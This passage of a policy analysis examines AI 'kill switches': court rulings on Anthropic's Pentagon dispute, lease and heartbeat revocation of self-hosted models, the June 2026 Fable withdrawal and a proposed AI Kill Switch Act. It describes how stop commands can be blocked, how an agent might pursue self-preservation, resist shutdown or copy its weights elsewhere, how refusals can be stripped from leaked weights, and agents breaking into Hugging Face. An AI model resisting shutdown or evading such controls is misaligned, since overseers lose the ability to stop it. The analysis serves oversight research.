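By the summer the government had stopped defending its main claim. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to deployed models. The government claimed no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model during an operation, which she treated as a concession that the fear was "entirely unfounded". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

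The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model before delivering it, in ways that testing might miss. Judge Lin replied that the Department tests each model before use, in the scenarios it intends to use it for, and controls when any new model is deployed. The Department had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it did not claim to have found any. She added that many defence IT suppliers could try to insert unwanted functions into an update.

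The finding on access is strong evidence because the government had the systems, its own engineers and a motive to prove Anthropic wrong. But "undisputed" means only that nobody contested the account, and Judge Lin did not send an expert to inspect the machines. The finding also covers only Anthropic. Whoever administers a partner's platform can presumably shut down the software running on it, but the government's case was not about the partners.

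### Removal in 180 days

On 5 March the Department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September. The instruction also covered contractors. Removal was much faster elsewhere in the government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for federal agencies, announced it would suspend Anthropic's models there at once. The Treasury no longer had them by the end of the following week.

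Those agencies probably reached Claude over a network, so an administrator could cut off access by changing a setting or, as the Department of Homeland Security planned, adding a firewall rule. The Department of War had built Claude into its own systems and its contractors' products, and needed replacements. The 180 days therefore show how long a customer may want to keep a model it has publicly called a national security threat, but they are a poor guide to how quickly the department could have stopped a dangerous model.

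Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. A few days before the announcement, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. Even where a developer has the technical ability to withhold updates, a government customer may have legal means to make it deliver them.

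### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected to the Department's use of a law aimed at saboteurs.

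The appeals court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September 2026. The law that Judge Lin applied defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter.

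The majority's reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having an off switch. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Department could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The opinion noted that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for. Judge Lin's order mentions one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

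The two rulings can be reconciled. Judge Lin found that Anthropic can't control a model after delivery, while the appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic trains into it beforehand. A trained refusal needs no network link, so it works behind an air gap. But after delivery, the developer can't add a refusal when it discovers a new danger, or remove one that turns out to be a mistake. Trained refusals limit what the model will do, but they don't let the developer revoke it.

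Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against hostile and deceptive conduct, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because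 it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

If the ruling stands, it could discourage developers from building off switches into models they supply to the US government. The National Law Review article points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment could "deny" the government access, and that a company able to push updates could "manipulate" its product. On that reading, the government could designate either company a supply chain risk. The same reasoning would cover a stop command or a lease. This reading goes further than the court's decision, which concerned trained restrictions, and the government would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that milder measures weren't available. But a developer's lawyers would probably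 advise against including a feature that the Department had described as a threat.

### Gemini on an air-gapped server

Google's air-gapped product is a commercial version of the same arrangement. Connected Gemini shuts down after 30 minutes without a heartbeat, but that rule can't apply unchanged to a machine that never contacts Google. Either the air-gapped software omits the heartbeat, or a machine inside the customer's building answers it, so Google can't stop the model by withholding a response.

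Cirrascale, which delivers Gemini as a ready-built server, describes a safeguard that needs no connection. It says the weights are held in volatile memory, so losing power erases the model, whether someone unplugs the server or the server shuts down automatically after a break-in. These are a seller's claims about its own product. Google Cloud's documentation partly supports them, since it describes weights running inside confidential virtual machines, but that documentation covers the connected version, which is in constant contact with Google.

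A server holds any model it is running in volatile memory, which is cleared when the server loses power. Revocation therefore depends mainly on where the server gets the weights when it restarts. Cirrascale's description is compatible with three arrangements.

| Where the weights and key are | After a power cut | What the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on disk, key stored in the server's own hardware | The server restarts without outside help | Nothing, for this server |
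| Encrypted weights on disk, key supplied at each start | The server waits for a key | The key |
| No weights on the server's disks | The server waits for a technician or a replacement | The reload |

If the key is on site, a power cut may take the model offline only briefly. At an assumed reading speed of 5 gigabytes per second, a server would load 500 gigabytes of weights from its own disks in 100 seconds. If the key or the weights have to come from outside, the model stays off until the developer or Cirrascale helps, so every power cut gives them a chance to refuse.

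Keeping the key on site seems the most likely arrangement, because a ministry that bought an air-gapped server for reliability would not want to wait for a technician after every power failure. It also leaves the developer with the least control. A buyer or a regulator could check whether the key is on site by cutting the power, turning the server back on without the vendor in the room and asking the model a question.

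If the server erases its key when someone opens the case, it can't restart without the vendor. If it only shuts down, the intruder can turn it on again, though the sealed hardware should still prevent them from reading the weights. Neither response affects someone who uses the model through its normal interface, such as an officer at the naval base who asks it for attack code.

To update the Cirrascale server, the customer can briefly open a private connection, or Cirrascale can replace the server with one that already has the new version. During the connection, the developer could also deliver a stop command, shorten a lease or refuse a key, if the software supports those steps. Replacing the server removes the old copy from the building, which a remote command can't do. But the customer decides when either happens. If the navy planned to replace its server every 12 months and the engineer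 found the dangerous phrasing at a random point in that cycle, the developer would wait an average of six months for the next replacement, and the navy could postpone it.

### Why some customers don't want an off switch

An enemy could exploit a developer's ability to stop a military's model by stealing the developer's signing key or jamming the link that carries the renewals. Regular messages to the developer would also reveal that a server was switched on and perhaps where it was, which a military may want to hide.

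Military customers may also distrust the developer. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. On this view, the company may refuse to sell the navy a model but shouldn't be able to withdraw it during an operation.

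That argument is strongest during an operation, when a commander can't easily replace a system that stops. It is weaker beforehand if the developer has said openly what its model will refuse to do, because the customer can test those refusals and buy something else. Claude Gov's two restrictions were in the contract throughout, and the Department used the model under them for about six months before it asked Anthropic to drop them.

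A European ministry that runs an American model depends on the developer and on the US government, which regulates the developer. President Trump's order of 27 February led several federal agencies to begin dropping Anthropic's products the same day. That order applied to American agencies, but a foreign ministry may wonder what would happen if the US government told a developer to stop serving the ministry's country. A model that needed daily renewal from California would stop within about a day. An air-gapped copy with its key on site would keep running, as it would have through the withdrawal of two hosted Claude models in June 2026.

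The ministry would still depend on the developer for new versions as its model became outdated, and perhaps for repairs. A ministry that mainly wants to prevent interference from abroad may be better served by an open-weight model, which it can also retrain, even if the best proprietary models are more capable.

### The safeguard that these customers give up

The first argument for keeping an off switch is that the developer may learn of a danger before the customer does. The engineer who finds the dangerous phrasing works for the developer, and the navy may not hear of it unless someone calls. The developer can't see the prompts, so it won't know if an officer is already using the phrase. With Claude Gov, the risk scores that might reveal such use never reach Anthropic. The Department could check them, but only if someone there has that job.

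An off switch also limits the damage if the machine is captured. If an enemy seized the navy's server with the key on board and the key had no expiry date, the enemy could use the model for as long as the hardware worked. Sealing would stop the enemy from copying the weights, but not from asking the model questions. Armed forces already plan for the capture of encrypted radios by changing the keys on a schedule and being able to erase them in an emergency. A military that wanted no outside control over its model could still do the same with the model's key.

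This suggests giving the customer control of the off switch. The navy's own security office, at a different base, could issue week-long permissions, which an officer would carry to the server or send over the navy's internal network. If the developer reported a flaw, the security office could refuse the next permission without the cooperation of the people who use the model. Neither the developer nor a foreign government could stop the server. The software would be the same as in an ordinary lease, except that it would use the navy's public key instead of the developer's.

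A switch like this would deal with a rogue officer, a captured server or a newly discovered flaw, provided the security office acted on the warning. It would not help if the navy itself were the danger, for example because its leadership had ordered the attack. Only a switch outside the navy's control would work then, and the navy has no reason to accept one.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the customer can be trusted to stop the model when it should. The Department of War had its own testing regime, its own administrators and a duty to obey the law. Anthropic thought two uses were dangerous enough to lose the contract over, but it had supplied the model without any technical means of preventing them. A private company in an air-gapped building has fewer people checking on it, and the chemical manufacturer may have nobody whose job is to look for misuse. A developer could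 reasonably deliver a model without an off switch to a navy with a working security office but refuse the same terms to the manufacturer.

The developer also has to decide which model to deliver, because it may never be able to change or replace a model behind an air gap. If it suspects that a model could write working attack code against industrial control systems, it could supply an earlier, less capable one, or remove the ability before delivery and test that the removal worked. For a US defence customer, the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes removing the ability legally risky, since the majority counted trained restrictions as manipulation. Supplying a weaker model and describing its limits openly would be safer for the developer, though the customer might buy a stronger one from a competitor.

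## How long an emergency shutdown takes

The time to stop a dangerous model runs from the start of the danger to the end of inference on the last copy. It divides into four parts:

1. Detection ends when the developer learns of the danger.
2. Decision ends when someone with the authority orders a stop.
3. Delivery ends when the order reaches the deployment. Refusing a renewal needs no delivery, because the developer simply stops answering.
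4. Effect ends when the last copy stops answering requests.

Leases, heartbeats and stop commands shorten only the time between the decision to shut a model down and the model stopping. Detecting the problem and making that decision depend mostly on people and can take much longer, even when the developer and its cloud partners run the model themselves.

### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later Anthropic withdrew both from every customer.

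The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the surrounding hours from unnamed sources. Copies of the companies' status pages give the times of the public notices: IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) for Anthropic, Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) for AWS, and Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) for Notion, a note-taking service that offered Fable in its product.

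| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday night | Amazon shows officials a report on a way round Fable's safeguards | |
| Friday, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | |
| 5:21 pm | The written order arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
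| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable | About 4 h 40 min |
| 11:04 pm, if Notion's clock uses UTC | Notion turns Fable off in its product | 5 h 43 min |

Amazon called two days after the release, so detection took two days at most. The decision took roughly 20 hours, from Thursday night to the written order. Officials spent hours on Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but the company refused.

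Developers can cut off a hosted model in seconds, as OpenAI's Control Room does, so Anthropic probably spent most of the four and a half hours after the order talking and working out how to comply. Axios reports that Anthropic's chief executive was still arguing the case with officials after learning the order was coming. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer with self-hosted customers would have the same problem, because it knows which company has a server but not which employees use it.

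The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so the suspension lasted between 18 and 19 days. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner, after the government approved them on 26 June.

### Finding out

Anthropic could investigate because it could see how people used the model. It keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days, runs classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation), and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. A self-hosted customer's prompts normally stay on the customer's premises. The developer learns from a heartbeat that the machine is on and its software is unaltered, but not what people ask the model.

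If an employee of the chemical manufacturer got the model to write attack code, the developer would have to hear about it from the manufacturer, a victim or the police. Attack code doesn't show which model wrote it, so a victim might never trace it to the manufacturer's server.

A developer that also sells the model as a hosted service has more ways to discover the dangerous phrasing. It may see someone try the phrasing on its own servers, or an outside researcher may report it, as Amazon did with Fable. What it learns either way also applies to the two hundred copies on customers' machines. A developer that sells the model only for self-hosting must rely on its own testing and whatever customers choose to report.

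Hosting doesn't guarantee quick detection either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began, according to OpenAI's August technical report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the breach a week before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July. In another case, an AI agent reportedly got into a Medicare portal on 18 June, and the developer running it didn't learn of this until August, at least six weeks later.

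The developer could get some warning of misuse from a self-hosted copy without reading any prompts. The sealed software could count the requests its safety filter blocks and send the total with each lease renewal. A jump from three a week to four hundred in a night would justify a call to the customer. However, the filter would miss requests phrased in ways it didn't recognise, which are the most dangerous, and some customers would refuse to send even the total.

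### Adding up the parts

Suppose the manufacturer's employee begins misusing the model and the developer finds out nine days later, as OpenAI did. Detection would probably take longer for a copy whose prompts the developer can't see. The developer then takes 24 hours to decide, slightly longer than the government took in June, and refuses every renewal from then on. The table gives the longest delay, in hours, for three kinds of deployment. The air-gapped server follows the navy's terms, with permissions that last 90 days.

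| | 30-minute heartbeat | 24-hour lease | Air-gapped, 90-day permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 216 | 216 | 216 |
| Decision | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Delivery | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect | 0.5 | 24 | 2,160 |
| Total | 240.5 (10 days) | 264 (11 days) | 2,400 (100 days) |
| Largest part | Detection, 90% | Detection, 82% | Effect, 90% |

In both connected deployments, most of the time passes before the developer knows there is a problem. At the assumed 5,000 tokens per second, a busy server would produce about 3.9 billion tokens in the nine days before the developer noticed, and 9 million in the last half-hour. Replacing the 24-hour lease with a 30-minute heartbeat would cut the total by only 9 per cent.

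If the engineer finds the dangerous phrasing before anyone misuses it, detection adds no delay. The heartbeat deployment then stops in 24.5 hours, nearly all of it spent on the decision. The leased deployment takes 48 hours, half for the decision and half for the lease to run out, so a heartbeat would roughly halve the delay. A short lease is therefore most useful to a developer that searches hard for flaws in its own models.

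The air-gapped copy takes 91 days to stop even then. Only the navy can shorten that by much. If it agreed to switch its server off within a day of a telephone call, the server would stop after 11 days in the first case and two days in the second. If the server had no lease and the navy refused to switch it off, there would be no upper limit on how long it could keep running.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

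If no one on duty overnight has the authority to order a shutdown, an engineer's report waits for a manager, then a lawyer, then the chief executive. After the June suspension, Anthropic announced that it would provide 24-hour staffing for the channels where people report ways to bypass its safeguards. This shortens the time before someone reads a report, but that person also needs to know what they are allowed to do about it.

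The government and Anthropic disagreed in June about what the evidence showed. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's later tests found that every other model it tried, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and saw the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's reaction was far out of line with the report's contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report, and said the takedown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

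Comparing the model with others took Anthropic and the government part of two weeks, which is too slow for an emergency. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with four questions that a developer could answer faster:

- How much more can an attacker do with this technique than with existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to use?
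- How easily can someone find it?

The dangerous phrasing in the engineer's report would score high on the first and third questions, since a single request produces working attack code. It would score lower on the second, because it works only for industrial control systems, and low on the fourth for as long as only the engineer knows it. If someone posted the phrasing on a forum, the fourth score would jump within hours. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity. To promise the same for a self-hosted copy, the developer needs one of the four powers or a quick way to send a patched filter.

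The amount of evidence a developer needs also depends on what a stop costs. Let *p* be the probability that the report is right, *q* the daily chance of a serious attack if it is, H the damage from such an attack, and C the daily cost of stopping every customer. Stopping is worthwhile on these terms if

p × q × H > C

Suppose a day without the model costs each of the two hundred customers $50,000, so C is $10 million. If H is $1 billion and *q* is 5 per cent, the expected damage from a real flaw is $50 million a day, and the developer should stop the model if it thinks the report is at least 20 per cent likely to be right. If the developer could disable only code writing, at a tenth of the cost, a 2 per cent likelihood would be enough to justify doing so, provided that this prevented the attack. The figures are invented and the formula leaves out deaths, but the example shows why developers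 should have a partial shutdown ready as well as a full one.

C also grows with the length of the suspension. At $10 million a day, a suspension as long as June's would cost about $185 million. A developer that can confirm or dismiss a report in two days can therefore justify suspending on weaker evidence than one that needs two weeks.

### Harm to customers, and liability

An emergency stop can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If a hospital uses a self-hosted model to summarise records for emergency doctors, the doctors would have to go back to reading the files. If a water company's engineers rely on the model to interpret alarms, a sudden halt could be dangerous. In June, Fable's customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. A self-hosting customer whose data can't leave the building would need a second model on site to switch to.

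Traefik's *What Happens If The Connection Goes Down?* (2026) recommends sending every request through a gateway, a program that can direct it to different models, and keeping an open-weight model as an alternative. Traefik sells such a gateway.

The developer could also treat customers differently. It might halt the manufacturer's copy immediately but give the hospital a day's notice, disabling code-writing in the meantime. To do this, the developer would need to list what each customer uses the model for before any emergency.

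Contracts will probably determine most of the liability. A developer that halts the hospital's model on a false report could face a claim for breach of contract. If it waits and an attacker uses the model against a water utility, the utility might sue, but it would have to show that the developer's delay caused the damage. TechTarget reports that some companies are already adding terms resembling a kill switch to their AI contracts. A useful term would specify who can order a stop, what evidence they need, what notice they owe, and who pays if the report is wrong.

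A customer can order a shutdown itself. A government can pressure the developer, but in June the US government had no law written for that purpose and used export controls instead.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 to fill that gap. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the June withdrawal as the reasons for the bill. Lieu's website carries a draft dated 13 July, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which may differ in places from the introduced version.

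The draft would have the Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, write rules within 90 days. Companies covered by the rules would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, shut the model down, and suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

DHS would have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is credible evidence of risk. These include slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which includes the water company and perhaps the hospital.

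The power to order a shutdown is narrower. DHS could use it only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The draft defines four kinds, all outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
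- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

An engineer's discovery of a dangerous phrasing is none of these, so DHS could not order the two hundred copies to stop on that evidence. It is less clear whether DHS could do so once the manufacturer's employee began using the phrasing. This might count as a loss of control because neither the developer nor the manufacturer intended the employee's goal, but the draft's examples all describe a model acting against instructions or on its own. DHS might have to wait until the attack had killed ten people or caused $100 million of damage.

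The bill also doesn't clearly cover the two incidents that prompted it. In the June incident, researchers found a way around some safeguards, but nobody had reported any harm. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer for DHS could argue that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment.

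A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity logs, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had complied. DHS would then verify this, inspecting the site if necessary. On a self-hosted machine, a stop routine that wipes memory could destroy records the company must preserve. The developer would still have its own copy of the weights, but the logs may exist only at the customer's site. The draft sets no deadline for the shutdown itself.

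The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and if DHS didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. If a developer could stop an air-gapped copy only by letting a 90-day permission run out, the maximum penalty would reach $1.8 billion, though DHS would have to consider the company's good faith. The draft also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. It has no clause protecting a company from customers' claims when it obeys an order.

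### Whether the bill reaches a customer's machine

A company is covered if it operates the model, or a system that contains it, and makes the model available to others through a programmatic interface, a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The model must have cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices, which might exclude a small model built for customers' own servers.

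| Company | Operates the model | Offers it through an interface or hosted service | $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that also sells hosted access | Yes | Yes | Plausible for the largest |
| Developer that only delivers copies | Doubtful | Doubtful | Possible |
| Partner cloud that runs the machines | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Chemical manufacturer | Yes | No | No |

If the developer of the two hundred copies also sells hosted access to the same model, it probably meets all three conditions. It would then have to keep the ability to stop inference of its model, and the draft doesn't limit that duty to the developer's own servers. Read literally, the duty covers the manufacturer's copy. For sealed deployments, the developer could comply with a lease that stops the model unless it is renewed. It could not comply for unsealed weights, so it would have to seal them or stop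 delivering them.

DHS may not adopt the literal reading when it writes the rules. It would have to update the definitions every year, taking into account how companies make a model's weights available, and could use that factor to explicitly include self-hosted copies or to leave them out. A company that sold only self-hosted copies would have a good argument that it neither operates the model nor offers it through anything like a hosted service. A lawyer at Reed Smith told TechTarget that the bill is aimed at the companies that make the technology available, and that the revenue threshold should reassure those that merely use it.

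A developer that supplies the military might face conflicting demands. The draft bill would require an off switch and has no exemption for military deployments, while a broad reading of the D.C. Circuit's ruling would count an off switch against the developer. Congress or the courts would have to decide which rule prevails.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use its power to order a shutdown quickly enough in a real intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. Events in June partly support his doubt about speed, because officials needed most of a day to issue an order about one company's hosted model. But the bill would also require companies to build the shutdown capability beforehand, which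 would shorten the time between an order and the shutdown, especially for self-hosted copies. Congress could keep that requirement even if it dropped the government's power to order a shutdown.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports requiring a kill switch and hoped in October for action before then, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. By 4 December several AI bills were circulating, but Congress had no clear consensus on which ideas to adopt, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If the bill lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will then control the House, and Lieu will be the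 fourth-ranking House Democrat.

### Speed of the four powers

These times start when the developer decides to shut the model down and end when inference stops, so they exclude the time needed to detect the problem and make that decision. The air-gapped column assumes sealed weights.

| Power | Connected, sealed | Connected, unsealed | Air-gapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting running inference | Usable if the developer built a stop channel: minutes, unless the customer blocks it | Only with the customer's cooperation: minutes, and the customer can restart | Only with the customer's cooperation: minutes after the customer agrees |
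| Refusing key renewal | Usable with a lease that fails closed: up to 30 minutes with Gemini's heartbeat, 16 to 24 hours with a 24-hour lease | Not usable | Usable with a lease: 60 to 90 days with 90-day permissions renewed every 30 |
| Withholding updates | Usable, but the model keeps running unless a minimum-version rule also applies | Usable, but the model keeps running | Usable, but the model keeps running |
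| Blocking new installations | Usable at once for new machines; if running copies need a new key at each restart, half stop in about 42 days at one random restart every 60 days | Stops new deliveries only; customers can still make copies | Usable at once for machines that need a key from outside; copies with a key on site keep running |

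## Whether any of the powers stops a dangerous model

A developer can use one of these powers within minutes and still fail to reach the copy of the model that is doing the damage. Success depends on who controls the machine running that copy and what that person wants.

Suppose the developer of the model that writes attack code has prepared well. The chemical manufacturer's copy is sealed and connected. It has a 24-hour lease that fails closed, and its software carries out signed stop commands. The key server gives keys only to registered machines. In an emergency, the developer uses all four powers at once.

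| Case | Halting | Refusing renewal | Withholding updates | Blocking new installations | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found, customer cooperates | Works | Works when the lease ends | Delays the correction | Keeps the number of copies down | The model stops |
| Customer misuses the model and resists | Fails if the customer blocks the message | Works when the lease ends | No effect on the copy | Prevents a second machine | The model stops within a day |
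| Intruder controls the customer's machines | Fails if the intruder drops the message | Works if the sealing holds | Helps the intruder | Keeps the model from starting elsewhere | The model stops within a day if the sealing holds |
| Model acts against its operator's intent | Works if the message arrives | Works when the lease ends | No effect on the copy | Keeps the model from starting elsewhere | The model stops, but what it started elsewhere continues |
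| Someone has copied the weights out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | The original stops and the copy runs |

### A customer that cooperates

When the engineer reports the dangerous phrasing, the manufacturer probably wants the model off as much as the developer does, and its administrator can remove it in minutes. The developer's own powers are then a backstop for customers it can't reach, for example on a Sunday. If the developer reaches 95 per cent of its two hundred customers on the first day, ten copies are still running that evening, and the developer stops them by the next day by refusing their renewals.

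A willing customer still has to find every copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". She was talking about AI in general, which runs on phones, laptops and data-centre machines. The key server's log would identify the sealed copies, but a customer with a readable file has to search its own backups and test servers, and may miss a copy.

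### A customer that resists

If a customer unplugs the network cable to block the stop command, the lease can't be renewed, so the model stops when the lease ends. The developer can stop the model without anyone's help, provided it knows about the misuse.

The customer keeps every answer it has already received and may have used them to train its own model, a technique called distillation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with AI security experts, treats distillation as an unsolved problem even for weights locked inside purpose-built hardware. If the manufacturer's server ran at a quarter of the assumed 5,000 tokens per second, it would produce about 9.7 billion tokens of training material in 90 days. The developer would see only that the customer had renewed its lease on time.

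A state is a much harder customer to stop. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for controlling AI models in use, including an off-switch. Commercial products already supply the technical basis for fifteen of them, but that rating assumes an operator who follows the rules. Against a state that runs the model itself, Ansari rated seventeen inadequate and none adequate. The other three, including attestation from protected hardware, kept partial value. Most of the mechanisms rely on a platform's own filters, records and quotas, and a state with its own servers doesn't use the platform.

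These ratings are judgements based on the documentation of four commercial vendors. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. Another assessor might change several of the ratings against a state, but probably not the overall result.

### An intruder on the customer's machines

Until someone notices the intrusion, none of the four powers helps against an intruder who has taken over the manufacturer's host computer. The intruder could drop the developer's messages, but gains more by letting them through. The sealed software is unaltered, so it passes attestation and the lease keeps renewing. Meanwhile, the intruder uses a stolen password to ask the model for attack code.

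Unauthorised users can gain access to hosted models too. Fortune (2026) relayed a report in April 2026 that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview continuously since its release, through the systems of one of Anthropic's vendors. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said that thousands of people across those companies probably had access and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The group was reportedly not using the model for cyberattacks.

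Once the manufacturer discovers the intruder, its staff may not be able to trust their own administration tools. The surest step is then to cut the server's power. The developer can refuse renewal without the staff's help. Neither step removes the intruder from the manufacturer's other computers.

A refusal works here only if the sealing holds. *CloakLM* (2026) describes how a model provider that rents machines in someone else's data centre keeps control of the software but gives up physical control of the hardware. The developer accepts the same arrangement with the manufacturer. Gekker and colleagues judge that today's protected hardware was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries.

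### A model that acts against its operator

Suppose the manufacturer uses the model as an agent that orders parts and maintains servers, and the agent starts pursuing a goal nobody gave it, such as keeping itself running. The code that checks the lease doesn't depend on the model's output. But an agent with administrator rights on the host can block a stop command, as an intruder can.

The lease still works if the agent cannot run programs inside the sealed virtual machine, so the developer should keep the agent's tools outside it. Blocking new installations also helps if the agent copies the encrypted weights to another server. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended that independent bodies regularly test whether advanced models can resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي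 من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

Self-hosting makes a physical stop easier. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, partly because large systems run in several data centres with backups that keep them going through an outage. The manufacturer's copy runs on one server in one room. If it is the server that Google certifies for Gemini, someone would have to unplug at least four of its six power supplies. The manufacturer's staff are also the most likely to notice the agent misbehaving, because the developer can't see what it does.

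### Weights that someone has copied out

None of the powers works on a readable copy on a stranger's machine, and such a copy can work nearly as well as the original. The leaked Mistral model was a quantised version, compressed by storing its numbers less precisely. After it appeared on the message board 4chan, early testers found that it matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model on most tests, according to The Decoder.

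Whoever holds the weights can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that this takes minutes and a few dozen training examples.

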